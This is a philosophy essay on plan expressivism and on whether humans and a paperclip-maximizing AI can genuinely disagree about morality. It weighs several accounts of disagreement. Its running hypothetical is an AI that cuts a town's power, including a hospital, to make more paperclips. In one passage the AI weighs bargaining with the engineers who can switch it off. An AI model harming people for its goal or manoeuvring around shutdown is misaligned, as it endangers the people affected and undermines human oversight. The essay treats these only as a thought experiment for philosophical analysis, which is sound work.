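# Moral disagreement between humans and an AI with alien plans, as plan expressivism understands it

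## What does it mean to say that a moral judgment is a plan?

Plan expressivism is the theory that to judge what a person ought to do is to plan what to do in that person's exact situation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard set it out in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). It belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral words mean and what kind of thinking moral thinking is, and it does not settle which acts are right. Gibbard had human beings in mind, but the theory explains moral judgment as planning, so if an AI can plan, the theory applies to it too, even if no human shares its goals.

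Plan expressivism is one kind of expressivism, the view that a sentence like "You ought to help him" gets its meaning from a practical state of mind that the speaker expresses. By contrast, anyone who knows what fact "The power is off" describes knows what that sentence means. *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Daskal 2009) traces expressivism from A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson, through R. M. Hare on some readings, to Simon Blackburn and Gibbard. Expressivists differ over which state of mind is expressed. Ayer and Stevenson thought it was an emotion, while Gibbard thinks it is a plan. They agree that the speaker is expressing the state, not reporting it. If "Cruelty is wrong" were a report on the speaker's feelings, someone who denied it would be reporting on her own, and the two would not be disagreeing.

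In his Berkeley lectures, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) uses an argument from G. E. Moore to explain why we might look for the meaning of "ought" in a state of mind. Two people can accept every finding of empirical science, grasp all the concepts and make no logical mistakes, yet still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. No fact of nature remains for them to disagree about. Similarly, suppose a man helps a stranger, at no gain to himself, because he thinks he ought to. A complete biological account of him would include his reaching that conclusion and acting on it, but not a further fact that he had concluded rightly. Gibbard proposes that the question science leaves unanswered is simply what to do.

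### The AI and the town's power supply

An AI controls a town's power supply and a paperclip factory. It can make 1,000 more paperclips by cutting off the town's power for a night. Its factual beliefs are accurate and its plans are consistent. Its only final aim, meaning the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is more paperclips. It plans to cut the power, and the townspeople judge that it ought not to.

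Philosophers discuss such cases because of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, making an AI more intelligent and better informed does not guarantee that it will come to care about the town.

The AI in this case knows what a night without power does to people, and its plans fit together, so the disagreement can't easily be put down to a false belief, such as that the town is empty, or to a contradiction among its plans. It has alien plans, which are consistent and well informed but serve final aims that humans do not share and find pointless or abhorrent. The case also treats the AI as an artificial planner, which means it has beliefs, aims and plans.

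### Planning for oneself and for someone else

Gibbard begins by stipulating that to conclude that an act is now "the thing to do" is to decide to do it. He then hypothesizes that the ordinary word "ought" works the same way. Daskal gives the example of having a dry throat. If Daskal says that he ought to take a drink because his throat is dry, he expresses a decision to drink. If you say the same of him, you express a plan, roughly "if in his shoes, take a drink".

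The second half of the example matters more, since people spend much of their moral thinking on lives they are not living. One can settle today what to do for the contingency of being Brutus on the Ides of March, knowing what he knew, even though nobody can now decide anything for him. A contingency plan, in this sense, is a settled answer to what to do in a given situation, including situations the planner will never be in. Gibbard accepts that this is not planning in the everyday sense. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005) report in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that he describes it as thinking as if one could plan what to do in another person's plight.

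A person's "exact situation" includes who that person is. If it didn't, someone could plan to drink if she were Daskal with a dry throat, and plan not to drink if she were in his place but still herself. Anyone who seemed to disagree with her about Daskal might then only be planning for the other case. So the townspeople's question is what to do if one is that AI, with its information, its options and everything else that is true of it, rather than what one of them would do at the controls of the grid.

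### "Okay" and "ought"

Ties are a problem for the slogan that thinking what one ought to do is thinking what to do. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because nothing favours either. If she instead chooses the left-hand bale, she has decided what to do, but she does not think she ought to have taken it rather than the right-hand one.

Gibbard therefore divides thinking what to do into two stages. In the first, a planner forms preferences among her alternatives, or "valences", as he also calls them. In the second, if several alternatives come out equal and best, she picks one because she has to do something. Judgments about what one ought to do belong wholly to the first stage, and he explains them with two ideas:

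- To believe that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it.
- A person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to do it.

Gibbard himself raises the objection that believing two acts are equally okay isn't a plan to do either of them. So perhaps we should start from okayness, as a property that some acts have and that people can come to know about, and explain plans afterwards. That would be a form of normative realism, the view that there are facts about what one ought to do, which our judgments can get right or wrong. Gibbard answers that he is explaining what *believing* an act okay consists in, and never offered to define "okay" in terms of plans. On his account, the belief consists in ruling out a preference, which is a step on the way to a plan.

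The word "plan" still causes difficulty because in English a plan usually includes arbitrary choices, such as which foot to put first. The strength of "ought" causes difficulty too. Silk (2022), in *Weak and strong necessity modals*, argues that English speakers can accept that someone ought to do something without settling that the norms actually in force make it necessary, whereas "must" does settle this. In his reply to commentators in the same volume, *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Gibbard explains that he uses "ought" in the strong sense, as equivalent to "must", and that he should perhaps drop "plan" and talk of what one permits oneself, requires of oneself or forbids oneself. To judge that the AI ought to leave the power on is then to require this of oneself for the case of being the AI.

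Seth Yalcin points out that "thinking what to do" is ambiguous. It can mean deciding how to act, or it can mean thinking what *is to be done*, which is the same as thinking what one ought to do, the very judgment the theory is meant to explain. "Requiring something of oneself" also sounds normative already. Gibbard replies that one can pick out the state of mind by its role in bringing about action, without using normative words. Once a planner has resolved her uncertainties, she forbids herself some alternatives and permits herself the rest. If only one is left, she does it. This reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it makes the theory depend on real minds having a state with that role.

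Another objection is that real people often think they ought to do something and then fail even to intend it. Schroeter and Schroeter note that most students of moral psychology treat this possibility, weakness of will, as a platitude, and that nobody who accepts it seems to misunderstand the word "ought". Gibbard responds that a man who thinks he ought to defy a bully but gives in is not of one mind, because the part of him that made him give in never accepted the plan to defy. Yalcin regards this as a tolerable idealization, much like the usual pretence in formal models of belief that believers see everything that follows from what they believe. The difficulty doesn't arise for the AI at the power station, which is consistent by stipulation and so does what it requires of itself.

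### Complete plans

If moral judgments are plans, we need an account of when plans are consistent. Gibbard holds that a planner's beliefs, plans and preferences are coherent if they could all belong to one complete contingency plan for living, together with one full way the world might be. Someone who plans to be in Berkeley today and on top of Mount Kenya today, while believing that she can't do both, has plans that she cannot carry out whatever she chooses. No one will ever carry out a plan for what to do if one were Brutus, but two conflicting plans for being Brutus are still inconsistent, because no complete contingency plan could contain them both.

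Gibbard calls a complete plan a hyperplan. A situation *s* consists of a possible world, an agent in it, and a time at which that agent has a choice. The set of alternatives open to the agent in *s* is *a*(*s*). A hyperplan *p* assigns to every situation *s* a subset *p*(*s*) of *a*(*s*), which contains the alternatives it permits, and it always permits at least one. It covers every agent, actual or merely possible.

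No human has a hyperplan. Schroeter and Schroeter imagine a goddess, Hera, who does, and contrast her with Joe, who has decided very little except that he will court Cunégonde. Joe's state of mind corresponds to the set of all hyperplans on which he courts her. Each is a way he could become fully decided without changing his mind. The model comes from the theory of belief, where philosophers often represent a belief by the set of possible worlds it leaves open. A judgment likewise gets its content from what it rules out.

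In this situation, the AI can cut the power or leave it on. A hyperplan can therefore permit only cutting it, permit only leaving it on, or permit either.

| Judgment about the AI's situation | Hyperplans ruled out |
|---|---|
| It ought to leave the power on | Those that permit only cutting; those that permit either |
| It is okay to leave the power on | Those that permit only cutting |
| Either is okay | Those that permit only cutting; those that permit only leaving on |
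| No view yet | None |
| It ought to cut the power | Those that permit only leaving on; those that permit either |

The table shows the difference between indifference and indecision. Someone who thinks that either choice is okay has a definite view, which rules out two of the three kinds of hyperplan, while someone who hasn't made up her mind has ruled out none. No hyperplan fits both the townspeople's judgment (top row) and the AI's (bottom row), but this alone doesn't show that the two sides disagree.

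Most judgments mix plans with beliefs, so Gibbard pairs each hyperplan with a way the world might be. Suppose that a woman in the town does not know how long the cut would last, so several worlds are open for her. Yalcin's test of what she thinks looks at every pair of a world and a hyperplan that she has not ruled out. If, in every pair, the hyperplan permits only leaving the power on in the AI's situation in that world, then she thinks that the AI ought to leave it on. The test has to go pair by pair because what a hyperplan permits depends on the situation.

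Gibbard uses hyperplans to answer what had been the standard complaint against expressivists, the Frege-Geach problem. Someone who says "If the AI ought to leave the power on, the engineers ought to stop it" does not express a plan to leave the power on, and may have no view about whether to do so. Yet "ought" has its usual meaning there, and the sentence figures in valid arguments. With hyperplans, an inference is valid when its premises together rule out everything that its conclusion rules out, whether or not anyone has adopted the plans in question. Daskal thinks that Gibbard and Blackburn have dealt with the problem. Schroeter and Schroeter call Gibbard's solution an important advance on his earlier attempts but decline to judge whether it succeeds completely.

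Hyperplans constrain moral judgments only slightly. A planner can treat two situations differently only if they differ in some factual way, so nobody can coherently condemn one power-cutting AI and excuse another that is identical in every factual respect. But Gibbard says explicitly that his metaethics allows any coherent answer to the question of what is right. A hyperplan that permits only what yields the most paperclips in every situation is as complete and consistent as a saint's.

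### Plans for guilt and resentment

So far "ought" has meant what one ought to do all things considered. Gibbard treats the word "wrong" more narrowly. In his example, you take a piece of cake that he had hoped to have, and he feels a flash of resentment. He then reflects that you had as much right to take it as he did, and concludes that his resentment is unwarranted. With luck, it subsides. His conclusion acts much like a plan not to resent you in such circumstances. Gibbard admits that talk of planning feelings sounds artificial, since no one chooses what to feel. But feelings respond somewhat to judgments about whether they are warranted, and that is enough for his purpose.

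A narrow moral judgment is a judgment that an act warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. Gibbard distinguishes it from a judgment about what one ought to do all things considered, because many acts that one ought not to do are merely silly or imprudent. For example, it may make sense to firmly rule out spending the rent on lottery tickets, but not to feel guilty about doing it.

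Stephen Darwall, who largely shares the account, points out a related gap in his chapter of the same volume. Someone might be able to do a great deal of good for others at terrible cost to herself. Two observers could agree that moral reasons favour the sacrifice but disagree about whether morality requires it. Neither is confused, so being morally required must be a different idea from having the best moral reasons behind it. Darwall takes them to disagree about whether she would deserve blame for declining if she had no excuse.

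Gibbard has since changed the formula. Guilt and resentment are responses to an act already done, and a person with a good excuse may deserve neither even though she did wrong. In his 2022 reply he accepts Howard Nye's proposal that wrongness concerns the feelings of obligation that are fitting while one is still deciding. He also says that Darwall and Nye have convinced him that an act is not wrong if the agent had sufficient reason to do it. In the 2006 lectures he had left open how closely the two kinds of judgment are connected. If he is now right, a townsperson cannot call the AI's act wrong in the narrow sense and also grant that cutting the power is okay for a being in its situation, so calling the act wrong commits her to a plan for that situation.

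### Mackie's objection and a rival answer

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values, if they existed, would be very odd. An objectively good act would have "to-be-doneness" built into it, so that merely knowing the act was good would give a person a motive to do it. Nothing else we know of is like that, and we would need an equally odd faculty to detect it. Mackie concluded that there are no such values and that ordinary moral claims, which presuppose them, are false.

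Gibbard agrees that to-be-doneness is no part of the fabric of the universe, but he denies that moral thought needs it to be. If judging that an act is to be done already consists in settling on it, or in requiring it of oneself, then the judgment includes the motive, and no peculiar property is needed to connect the two. Biology explains why creatures like us make such judgments. Knowing where a lion is doesn't help an animal that responds by approaching it, so organisms with beliefs also need aims, and those with language can discuss their aims. We can describe all of this without mentioning moral facts.

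This removes the need for a strange property, but not quite the need for a strange faculty. Gibbard concedes that planning rests on intuition too. If he keeps asking himself why he counts the prospect of suffering against an act, he eventually runs out of reasons and still confidently counts it. But he adds that such an intuition is only this confident weighing, so nobody has to perceive a realm of moral facts to have one. An AI could give weight to paperclips in the same way, with confidence and no further reason.

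Philip Pettit would answer Mackie differently. He is a cognitivist, so he takes a moral judgment to be a belief, true or false depending on how things are. In the 1990s he and Frank Jackson proposed that words such as "fair" and "right" get their meaning from a web of shared commonplaces, which connect them with one another, with kinds of conduct and with what moves people to act. Rightness is whatever ordinary property fits the place of "right" in this web, so there is nothing queer about it. An AI that had learned the web could presumably find out that cutting off the town is wrong, just as it could find out the voltage, but the discovery might not move it to act accordingly.

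Gibbard's reason for resisting is again Moore's. If someone proposes that rightness is any ordinary property, a competent speaker can understand the proposal and still doubt it. Gibbard thinks she is doubting whether to go by that property in deciding what to do. On his account, an AI that accepts every fact about the town and still plans to cut the power does not believe that it ought to leave the power on.

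## When do two clashing plans amount to a disagreement?

No hyperplan can include both the AI's plan to cut the power and the townspeople's plan to leave it on, but two thoughts can exclude each other in a formal model without anyone disagreeing. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, discusses a man in Canberra who thinks "Sydney is nearby" and someone far away who thinks it isn't. A model can represent their thoughts as sets with no members in common, though each is right about his own location. Dreier also invents the sentence "It is throbby in here", which a person may assert whenever he has a headache. Someone without a headache could deny it, and the two could keep challenging each other, but the only difference between them is that one has a headache and the other doesn't.

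Perhaps the AI and the town are like this, with different aims but no disagreement. Expressivists can't rule this out by saying that one side's judgment is true and the other's false, because they don't explain moral judgment by starting from truth. They have to find the disagreement in the two states of mind.

Ordinary speakers seem willing to count clashing plans as disagreement. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, told 200 people about Buba and Kiki, who have decided to spend the evening together and think a film and a restaurant equally good. Both dread seeming indecisive, so Buba arbitrarily picks the film, Kiki arbitrarily picks the restaurant, and neither will budge. They have no conflicting beliefs about which would make the better evening. The researchers excluded people who misread the story, and 80 per cent of the rest said that Buba and Kiki disagree.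 *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* reaches the same conclusion from how ordinary speakers describe clashes of intention.

"Disagreement" can mean an argument people are having or a relation between what they think, and only the relation matters here. In John MacFarlane's example, the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians disagreed about whether to bury or burn the dead before any traveller had told either people about the other. The AI and the town could likewise disagree without communicating.

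### Desires that cannot both come true

Stevenson proposed in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. For example, two friends are going out to dinner together, and one wants a place with music while the other wants a place without. They can't both get what they want, and Stevenson thought this conflict was a large part of their disagreement.

On the simplest version of this idea, the AI and the town disagree because the AI wants the power off tonight and the town wants it on. But so far they have only a conflict of aims, like two tennis players who each want to win the same match or two burglars who want the same diamond. The members of each pair cannot both get what they want, but it is hard to say what they disagree *about*.

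Stevenson excluded the tennis players by requiring that, for two people to disagree, at least one must have a motive for changing the other's attitude or calling it into question. Bernard (2025), in *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists*, replies that the Greeks and the Indians had no such motive, because they had never heard of each other. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley point out that someone may disagree with a dying relative about the afterlife without wanting to change her mind.

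The condition also wrongly makes disagreement with the AI depend on whether anyone has a motive to change its attitude. If the town's engineers hope to retrain the AI, they have such a motive, so they disagree with it. If they then decide that disconnecting it would be quicker, they lose the motive, and by Stevenson's test they no longer disagree with the AI, although no engineer has changed her mind about what it ought to do.

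Simon Blackburn looks instead to what people have to settle together. If he wants to permit smoking in the house and his wife wants to forbid it, they disagree because only one of them can have their way, whereas people with different rules for separate houses don't disagree. He compares ethics to a discussion of the rules for a house we all share. His account seems to fit the AI and the town, since they share a power grid. But Bernard objects that the Greeks and Indians shared no house, and neither would the AI and people who read about the blackout a hundred years later and think it ought not to have caused it.

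### Brutus and Caesar

Desires are also a poor guide to disagreement when a person thinks someone ought to do what she hopes he won't. Gibbard's example is Brutus and Caesar on the Ides of March. Caesar wants to go to the Senate, and Brutus, who has joined the plot to kill him there, wants him to go too. Caesar's going would satisfy them both, so on Stevenson's account they have nothing to disagree about. Yet Caesar thinks he ought to go, while Brutus thinks Caesar ought to stay at home, because going is against Caesar's interests. Gibbard explains Brutus's judgment as a contingency plan to stay at home if he is Caesar, in exactly Caesar's situation. Caesar plans to go in that situation. They disagree in plan, even though they want the same thing, because no one can adopt both plans for that situation.

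A woman in the town who sells candles may hope for a blackout, as the AI does, and still disagree with its plan, since she judges that the AI ought not to cause one.

Two parties can also have conflicting aims without disagreeing. Núñez, in *Expressivism, Moral Psychology and Direction of Fit*, mentions the egoist who thinks that everyone ought to do what is best for themselves. If a townsman with this view thinks more paperclips are best for the AI, he'll conclude that it ought to cut the power, and he may still do everything he can to stop it. His aims conflict with the AI's, but he doesn't disagree with it about what it ought to do. So an account of disagreement in plan can't rely only on whether the parties are in conflict.

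### Two planners and only one Caesar

Brutus will never be Caesar, and if he were, there would be no other Caesar to carry out the plan of going. Bernard sets out the resulting objection that whenever one of the two men can act on his plan for being Caesar, the other can't, so neither plan interferes with the other. Perhaps, then, the two men merely plan differently and don't disagree.

Gibbard counts the agent's identity as part of the situation, but Núñez thinks this isn't enough to ensure a disagreement. In his example, Sally is playing chess against Jack and would win by castling. Jack hopes she won't see the move, but he thinks players ought to make their best move, so he judges that she ought to castle. Judy, who is watching, thinks one ought to let other people win, so she judges that Sally ought not to castle. Jack and Judy plainly disagree. But on Gibbard's account, Jack's judgment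 is a plan for what Jack is to do if he is Sally, and Judy's is a plan for what Judy is to do if she is Sally.

Núñez compares this with belief. If Jack believes that he would castle if he were Sally, and Judy believes that she wouldn't if she were Sally, their beliefs are consistent, because each belief is about the person who holds it. Núñez asks why plans should be any different. Gibbard says that disagreement requires "stability of subject matter", and Núñez concludes that Gibbard's account hasn't secured it.

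This comparison seems weaker than Núñez allows. If being Sally means being exactly like her, including her temperament and habits, then predicting what one would do as Sally is the same as predicting what Sally will do, and two people who predict different things disagree. Both predictions can be right only if Jack keeps some of his own traits when he imagines being Sally, which Gibbard rules out by speaking of exact situations. But this defence assumes that two people can plan for the same case of being Sally, and whether a human can plan for being the AI is a separate question.

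Dreier raises a further difficulty, which is that someone can disagree with a plan without having an incompatible plan. For example, someone might think the AI is permitted either to cut the power or to leave it on. She disagrees with the townspeople, who think it must leave the power on, yet she has no plan to cut it. Hyperplans that permit either course can represent her view, but Dreier objects that this doesn't explain what state of mind she is in. If we answer that she is in the state of disagreeing with people who require the power to stay on, we use the idea we were trying to explain. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley note that Gibbard sometimes treats disagreement as primitive, meaning that he doesn't try to define it. That is a respectable position, but it gives us no way to find out whether the AI and the town disagree.

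### The value of thinking together

Gibbard thinks Brutus's plan should matter to Caesar because people plan better when they draw on one another's thinking, which helps them "manage the chess of life". Bernard illustrates this by pointing out that Brutus knows about the conspiracy and Caesar doesn't, so Caesar would do well to take Brutus's view of his situation seriously. If Caesar adopted Brutus's plan, he would have to give up his own plan to go to the Senate. As Bernard reads Gibbard, the two plans clash, even though they belong to different people, because each man could adopt the other's.

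This works for Caesar, who is missing a fact that would save his life, but the AI at the power station is missing no such fact, and its plans contain no muddle for a neighbour to sort out. When the townspeople tell it to leave the power on, they are relying on a concern for the town that it doesn't have. It wants to know only how to get more paperclips, and they can teach it nothing about that. They might learn a lot from it about power grids, but nothing they would count as guidance about what is worth pursuing.

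The AI may still need to deal with the engineers. If they can switch it off, it has every reason to find out what they plan to do and perhaps to bargain with them. This gives it a reason to take account of what they will do, but no reason to accept their answer to the question of what to do if one is the AI. Only a reason of the second kind would make their plan a candidate for adoption.

Michael Ridge argues in *Impassioned Belief* (2014) that if people disagree only where it is worth their while to consider each other's plans, then they do not disagree where discussion has no point. They are instead at an impasse, a clash of plans in which neither side has reason to take the other's plan into account. Ridge thinks Gibbard would probably have to accept this.

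It is hard to accept that we disagree only with those whose plans we would consider adopting. Bernard remarks that the people whose plans one would never consider adopting, such as amoralists, may be the people one disagrees with most. An AI with alien plans is an extreme example. On this view, the townspeople would disagree with a neighbour who wanted to dim the street lamps by ten per cent, because she might have a point, but not with the machine that planned to black out the hospital.

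The result is also unstable. Suppose an engineer knows that a sudden power cut would wreck the factory's own machines, and the AI doesn't. The AI would gain by listening to her, so the two count as disagreeing about whether it ought to cut the power. After she explains the problem, the AI finds a way to protect the machines and returns to its plan. It now has nothing more to learn from her, so they no longer count as disagreeing, even though its plan and her judgment are the same as before she spoke. Whether people disagree seems to be a separate question from whether they would gain from discussing it.

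### What each would candidly advise

Ridge keeps Gibbard's idea that normative judgments are for sharing but drops the requirement that anyone should benefit. He calls his account disagreement in prescription. Two people disagree about whether someone is to do a thing in certain circumstances when, under conditions of "honesty, full candour, and non-hypocrisy", one would advise doing it, the other would advise something else, and the person advised could not rationally follow both pieces of advice.

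The definition goes by the advice a person would give if he were being candid, because his actual advice might be a lie. A poker player who knows that his opponent ought to fold, for example, might advise her to raise because he wants her to. Two people who suppose opposite things for the sake of argument don't disagree under this definition, because voicing a supposition isn't advising anyone to share it.

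The AI and the town disagree by this test. A townsperson would candidly advise an agent in the AI's situation to leave the power on, while the AI, if it were candid, would advise that agent to cut it. An AI with this one aim would presumably say whatever brought in the most paperclips, but the test concerns only what it would advise if it were candid. The AI would also ignore the town's advice, but that doesn't affect whether they disagree.

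Bernard reports that Bex-Priestley and Shemmer question what "non-hypocrisy" means. The obvious reading is that you advise people to do what you would do in their place. In that case the advice just expresses Gibbard's contingency plans, and we still have to explain why it matters that two people have different ones. Ridge partly answers this by locating the clash in the one person who receives both pieces of advice. But they clash in her only if she takes both to heart. The AI will not take the town's advice to heart, and it is not obvious why a clash in an imaginary AI that did should determine whether the real one disagrees with anybody.

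### Plans that would not fit in one mind

Worsnip (2019), in *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence*, holds that two people disagree, roughly, when they have attitudes that it would be incoherent for one person to hold together. This account does not rely on advice. Someone who believes that the earth is flat disagrees with someone who believes that it is a sphere, because it would be incoherent to believe both. The test also works when the attitudes are of different kinds. In Shemmer and Bex-Priestley's example, Becky intends to build a time machine, and Kristov believes that time travel is impossible.

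Worsnip's idea suits plan expressivism well, because Gibbard has an account of when a planner's plans are coherent. Nobody could coherently require herself, if she is the AI, both to cut the power and to leave it on. So the AI and the town disagree, even if they never speak and neither has anything to learn from the other.

The best-known problem for this view comes from arbitrary choices. Bernard retells a counterexample of Shemmer and Bex-Priestley's as a story about ice cream. Two friends who are meeting for ice cream have agreed that whoever arrives first will order the same flavour for both, and that they don't mind which. One decides on vanilla for the case of being whichever friend arrives first, and the other decides on chocolate for the same case. One person couldn't coherently hold both plans, but it would be strange to say that the friends disagree.

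In the original example, Buba and Kiki are happy to spend the evening apart, and Buba picks a film while Kiki picks dinner. Worsnip replies to the plain version of such cases that Buba's plan is for *Buba* to see a film and Kiki's is for *Kiki* to dine, and one person could coherently hold both. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley therefore have Buba choose a film for both Buba's situation and Kiki's, and Kiki choose dinner for both. One person could not coherently hold both of these plans, but there still seems to be no disagreement.

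This is a good counterexample to Worsnip's general definition, but it doesn't apply to the power station. Picking between tied options plays no part in Gibbard's account of "ought", and both friends think either flavour is okay. If we apply Worsnip's test only to what planners require and permit, and not to what they merely pick, the friends agree. But the AI rules out leaving the power on, rather than picking the power cut at random, and the townspeople rule out cutting it.

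Shemmer and Bex-Priestley also worry that, since minds never actually merge, I may have no reason to form plans that would fit together with yours. This worry does apply to a human and an AI with alien plans, because it is hard to think of a reason either would have. Worsnip can reply that he was explaining what it is to disagree, and that whether we have a reason to do something about a disagreement is a separate question. The Greeks and Indians had no reason to align their funeral customs either. This reply seems right, though it means that a disagreement with the AI, in Worsnip's sense, might give neither side any reason to reconsider.

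### Disagreement within a common project

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A normative theory of disagreement*, think that two people disagree when they have different attitudes and share a project whose standards for forming such attitudes imply that, given the difference, at least one of them has reason to change. If Andy plans to paint a fence red and Bianca plans to paint it green, they disagree if they are painting it together, but not if they are competing to see who can cover more of it.

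Anyone who has beliefs shares the project of getting them right. So the AI and the townspeople would disagree if it thought the hospital had a generator and they thought it didn't. It is much less clear that they share a project when it comes to cutting the power. They look more like the contestants at the fence, so on this account they probably don't disagree about what the AI ought to do.

That conclusion is only probable because Bex-Priestley and Shemmer leave open whether being part of a common project is itself a normative matter. The townspeople might hold that anything in charge of a town's power is part of the project of keeping the town supplied, whatever it wants, and the AI would deny this. Gibbard's appeal to shared planning can lead to the same problem, because on his theory, judging that the AI ought to listen to the town already means planning to listen if in the AI's situation,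 and the AI plans the opposite. In either case, the two sides would be divided over whether they had anything to discuss.

### Deciding on the AI's behalf

Bernard wants to keep the verdict that people disagree with amoralists and explain it by what normative judgments do. He takes his account of normative judgment from Alisabeth Ayars, who distinguishes decisions from intentions. A decision ends deliberation, and its role is to settle which intentions an agent is to have. People sometimes make decisions for others, as when a friend hands over a choice. Ayars holds that to judge that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro is to decide that Aisha climb it. Making that decision doesn't require imagining being Aisha, so two people who judge her case are both deciding about the same person.

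Bernard takes from Neil Sinclair the idea that two people disagree when they have mental states that cannot all fulfil their functions together. Beliefs have the function of representing the world accurately, and two contradictory beliefs can't both do so. A decision about Aisha has the function of producing an intention in her. If one person decides that she is to climb and another decides that she isn't, both decisions could fulfil their functions only if she intended to climb and also intended not to. Bernard follows Michael Bratman in holding that an agent's intentions are consistent only if it is possible to carry them all out. Aisha can't carry out both of these, so the two decisions cannot fulfil their functions together, and the two people disagree.

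Bernard's amoralist, Phil, sees no reason not to kill. We can still decide that Phil ought not to, giving weight on his behalf to reasons he doesn't recognise. The case of the AI is very similar. The townspeople decide that it is to leave the power on, and they count the harm to the town as a reason for it to do so. The AI decides to cut the power. No agent could consistently form both intentions, so they disagree, even though the town's decision will never reach the AI. Bernard finds disagreement only where two decisions necessarily obstruct each other. A man who decides to eat better and never does so doesn't thereby disagree with himself, because his decision *could* have led him to eat better.

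Bernard's account also lets the egoist in the town be consistent, which Ayars's version does not. Ayars holds that a person's decisions have to be jointly realisable, so an egoist who judged that the AI ought to cut the power and that she herself ought to stop it would be incoherent. Bernard sides with Margaret Shea, who offers a counterexample. A lonely great-aunt may have only one visitor this weekend. Bob has promised to go, but his sister Ann knows that he won't. It seems coherent to think that Bob should visit and that, since he won't, Ann should, even though they can't both go. Bernard requires consistency only among the intentions that the decisions would produce in any one agent. The egoist's two judgments concern different agents, each of whom could have the relevant intention without inconsistency.

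Núñez is sceptical about the idea behind all this. He says that Ayars's decisions, when they are about other people, seem to play no causal role in the mind of the person who makes them, and he finds this closer to a restatement of the problem than a solution. The AI case illustrates his point, since it is hard to see how a townsperson's state of mind could have the function of producing an intention in a machine that pays her no attention. Bernard's best answer is probably that functions belong to kinds of state. Decisions about other people often shape what those people intend, through advice, so the townsperson's decision may have the same function even though it has no chance of fulfilling it.

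Bernard's account also changes the theory, because a townsperson who judges that the AI ought to leave the power on is now deciding for the AI instead of planning what to do if she is the AI. Gibbard's talk of exact situations then has no role. A plan expressivist who wants to keep that talk would do better to use Worsnip's test, limited to what planners require and permit. The test explains why the ice-cream friends agree and the AI and the town don't, without appealing to any motive, benefit or project beyond the two judgments.

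All the accounts in the table below assume that the AI's conclusion is a judgment about what it ought to do, but some critics doubt that an AI with such aims has the concept "ought".

| Account | Do the AI and the town disagree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson, desires alone | Yes, but so do tennis players | They cannot both get what they want |
| Stevenson, with a motive added | Only while one side wants to change the other's attitude | Disconnecting the AI would remove the motive |
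| Gibbard, shared planning | No, they are at an impasse | Neither gains by considering the other's plan |
| Ridge | Yes | Their candid advice to an agent in the AI's situation would conflict |
| Worsnip | Yes | One mind could not coherently hold both plans |
| Bex-Priestley and Shemmer | Probably not | They share no project that gives either a reason to change |
| Bernard | Yes | The two decisions could not both produce consistent intentions in the AI |

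## Does an AI with alien plans ask the same question as we do?

Two answers can conflict only if they address the same question. By Worsnip's test, the AI and the town disagree because one mind couldn't coherently hold both their plans. But suppose that when the AI concludes "I ought to cut the power", it uses "ought" to mean only "this yields the most paperclips". The townspeople know that a blackout would yield more paperclips, and they can believe this while still requiring the power to stay on. In that case, the AI has answered a question about paperclips and the town has answered one about what to do, so they don't disagree.

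### Two machines with nothing to argue about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that there is no shared question in such cases. He held that two parties disagree only if they are talking about the same thing, so that they could in principle agree about it, and only if one of them could be wrong about it. A machine that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes pencils will use the same steel differently, but in his view they don't disagree about anything. To disagree about which of them should run a factory, they would have to mean the same thing by "should". But one ranks everything by paperclips and the other by pencils, and Yudkowsky thinks there is no neutral "should" apart from these two standards for them to have opinions about.

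Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about the Pebblesorters, a species whose whole purpose is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader once declared that 91 was correct too, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles. Neither disputed number is prime, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

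The Pebblesorters' disputes meet both of Yudkowsky's conditions, because the Pebblesorters are all after the same property and any of them can be wrong about whether a heap has it. A human with a calculator could settle most of these disputes, but she wouldn't start scattering incorrect heaps. She could keep a pile of 91 pebbles on her desk without contradicting the Pebblesorters, because she agrees that the pile is incorrect in their sense and doesn't care. In the story, they are about to build an AI, and most of them are sure it will be clever enough to see that a heap of eight is incorrect. The AI might see this and still build heaps of eight.

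The AI at the power station could likewise know that cutting the power is wrong in the human sense of the word. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI and the townspeople might agree completely about what is wrong and differ only in what they do.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this argument also rules out disagreement between humans. Suppose Bob uses "wrong" to refer to whatever his own standards forbid, and Sally uses it to refer to whatever hers forbid. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If his standards forbid it and hers allow it, both have said something true, so on this argument they don't disagree, just as the two machines don't.

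Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about what his own standards forbid, because they are like a short computer program that would take an enormous time to run. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or a confused idea of what a person is. He may have decided not to be guided by his religious upbringing without noticing that it still influences his verdict. If Sally's standards are close enough to his, the two of them are trying to work out the same answer, as the warring countries were with 1,957. Yudkowsky includes even some psychopaths in this common frame of reference, those who would, if fully informed, take a pill that made them care about others. He excludes the paperclip maximizer because it would refuse the pill.

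This reply lets most human disagreements count as real, but it makes Bob and Sally's disagreement depend on whether their standards would give similar answers when fully worked out. Yudkowsky accepts that if the standards turned out to be too different, Bob and Sally would have been mistaken in thinking that they disagreed. Chappell finds this hard to believe. He thinks that two people could each keep their view of abortion whatever else they learned, and still disagree morally. He seems right, because whether Bob and Sally disagree tonight shouldn't depend on the result of a calculation that nobody will ever finish.

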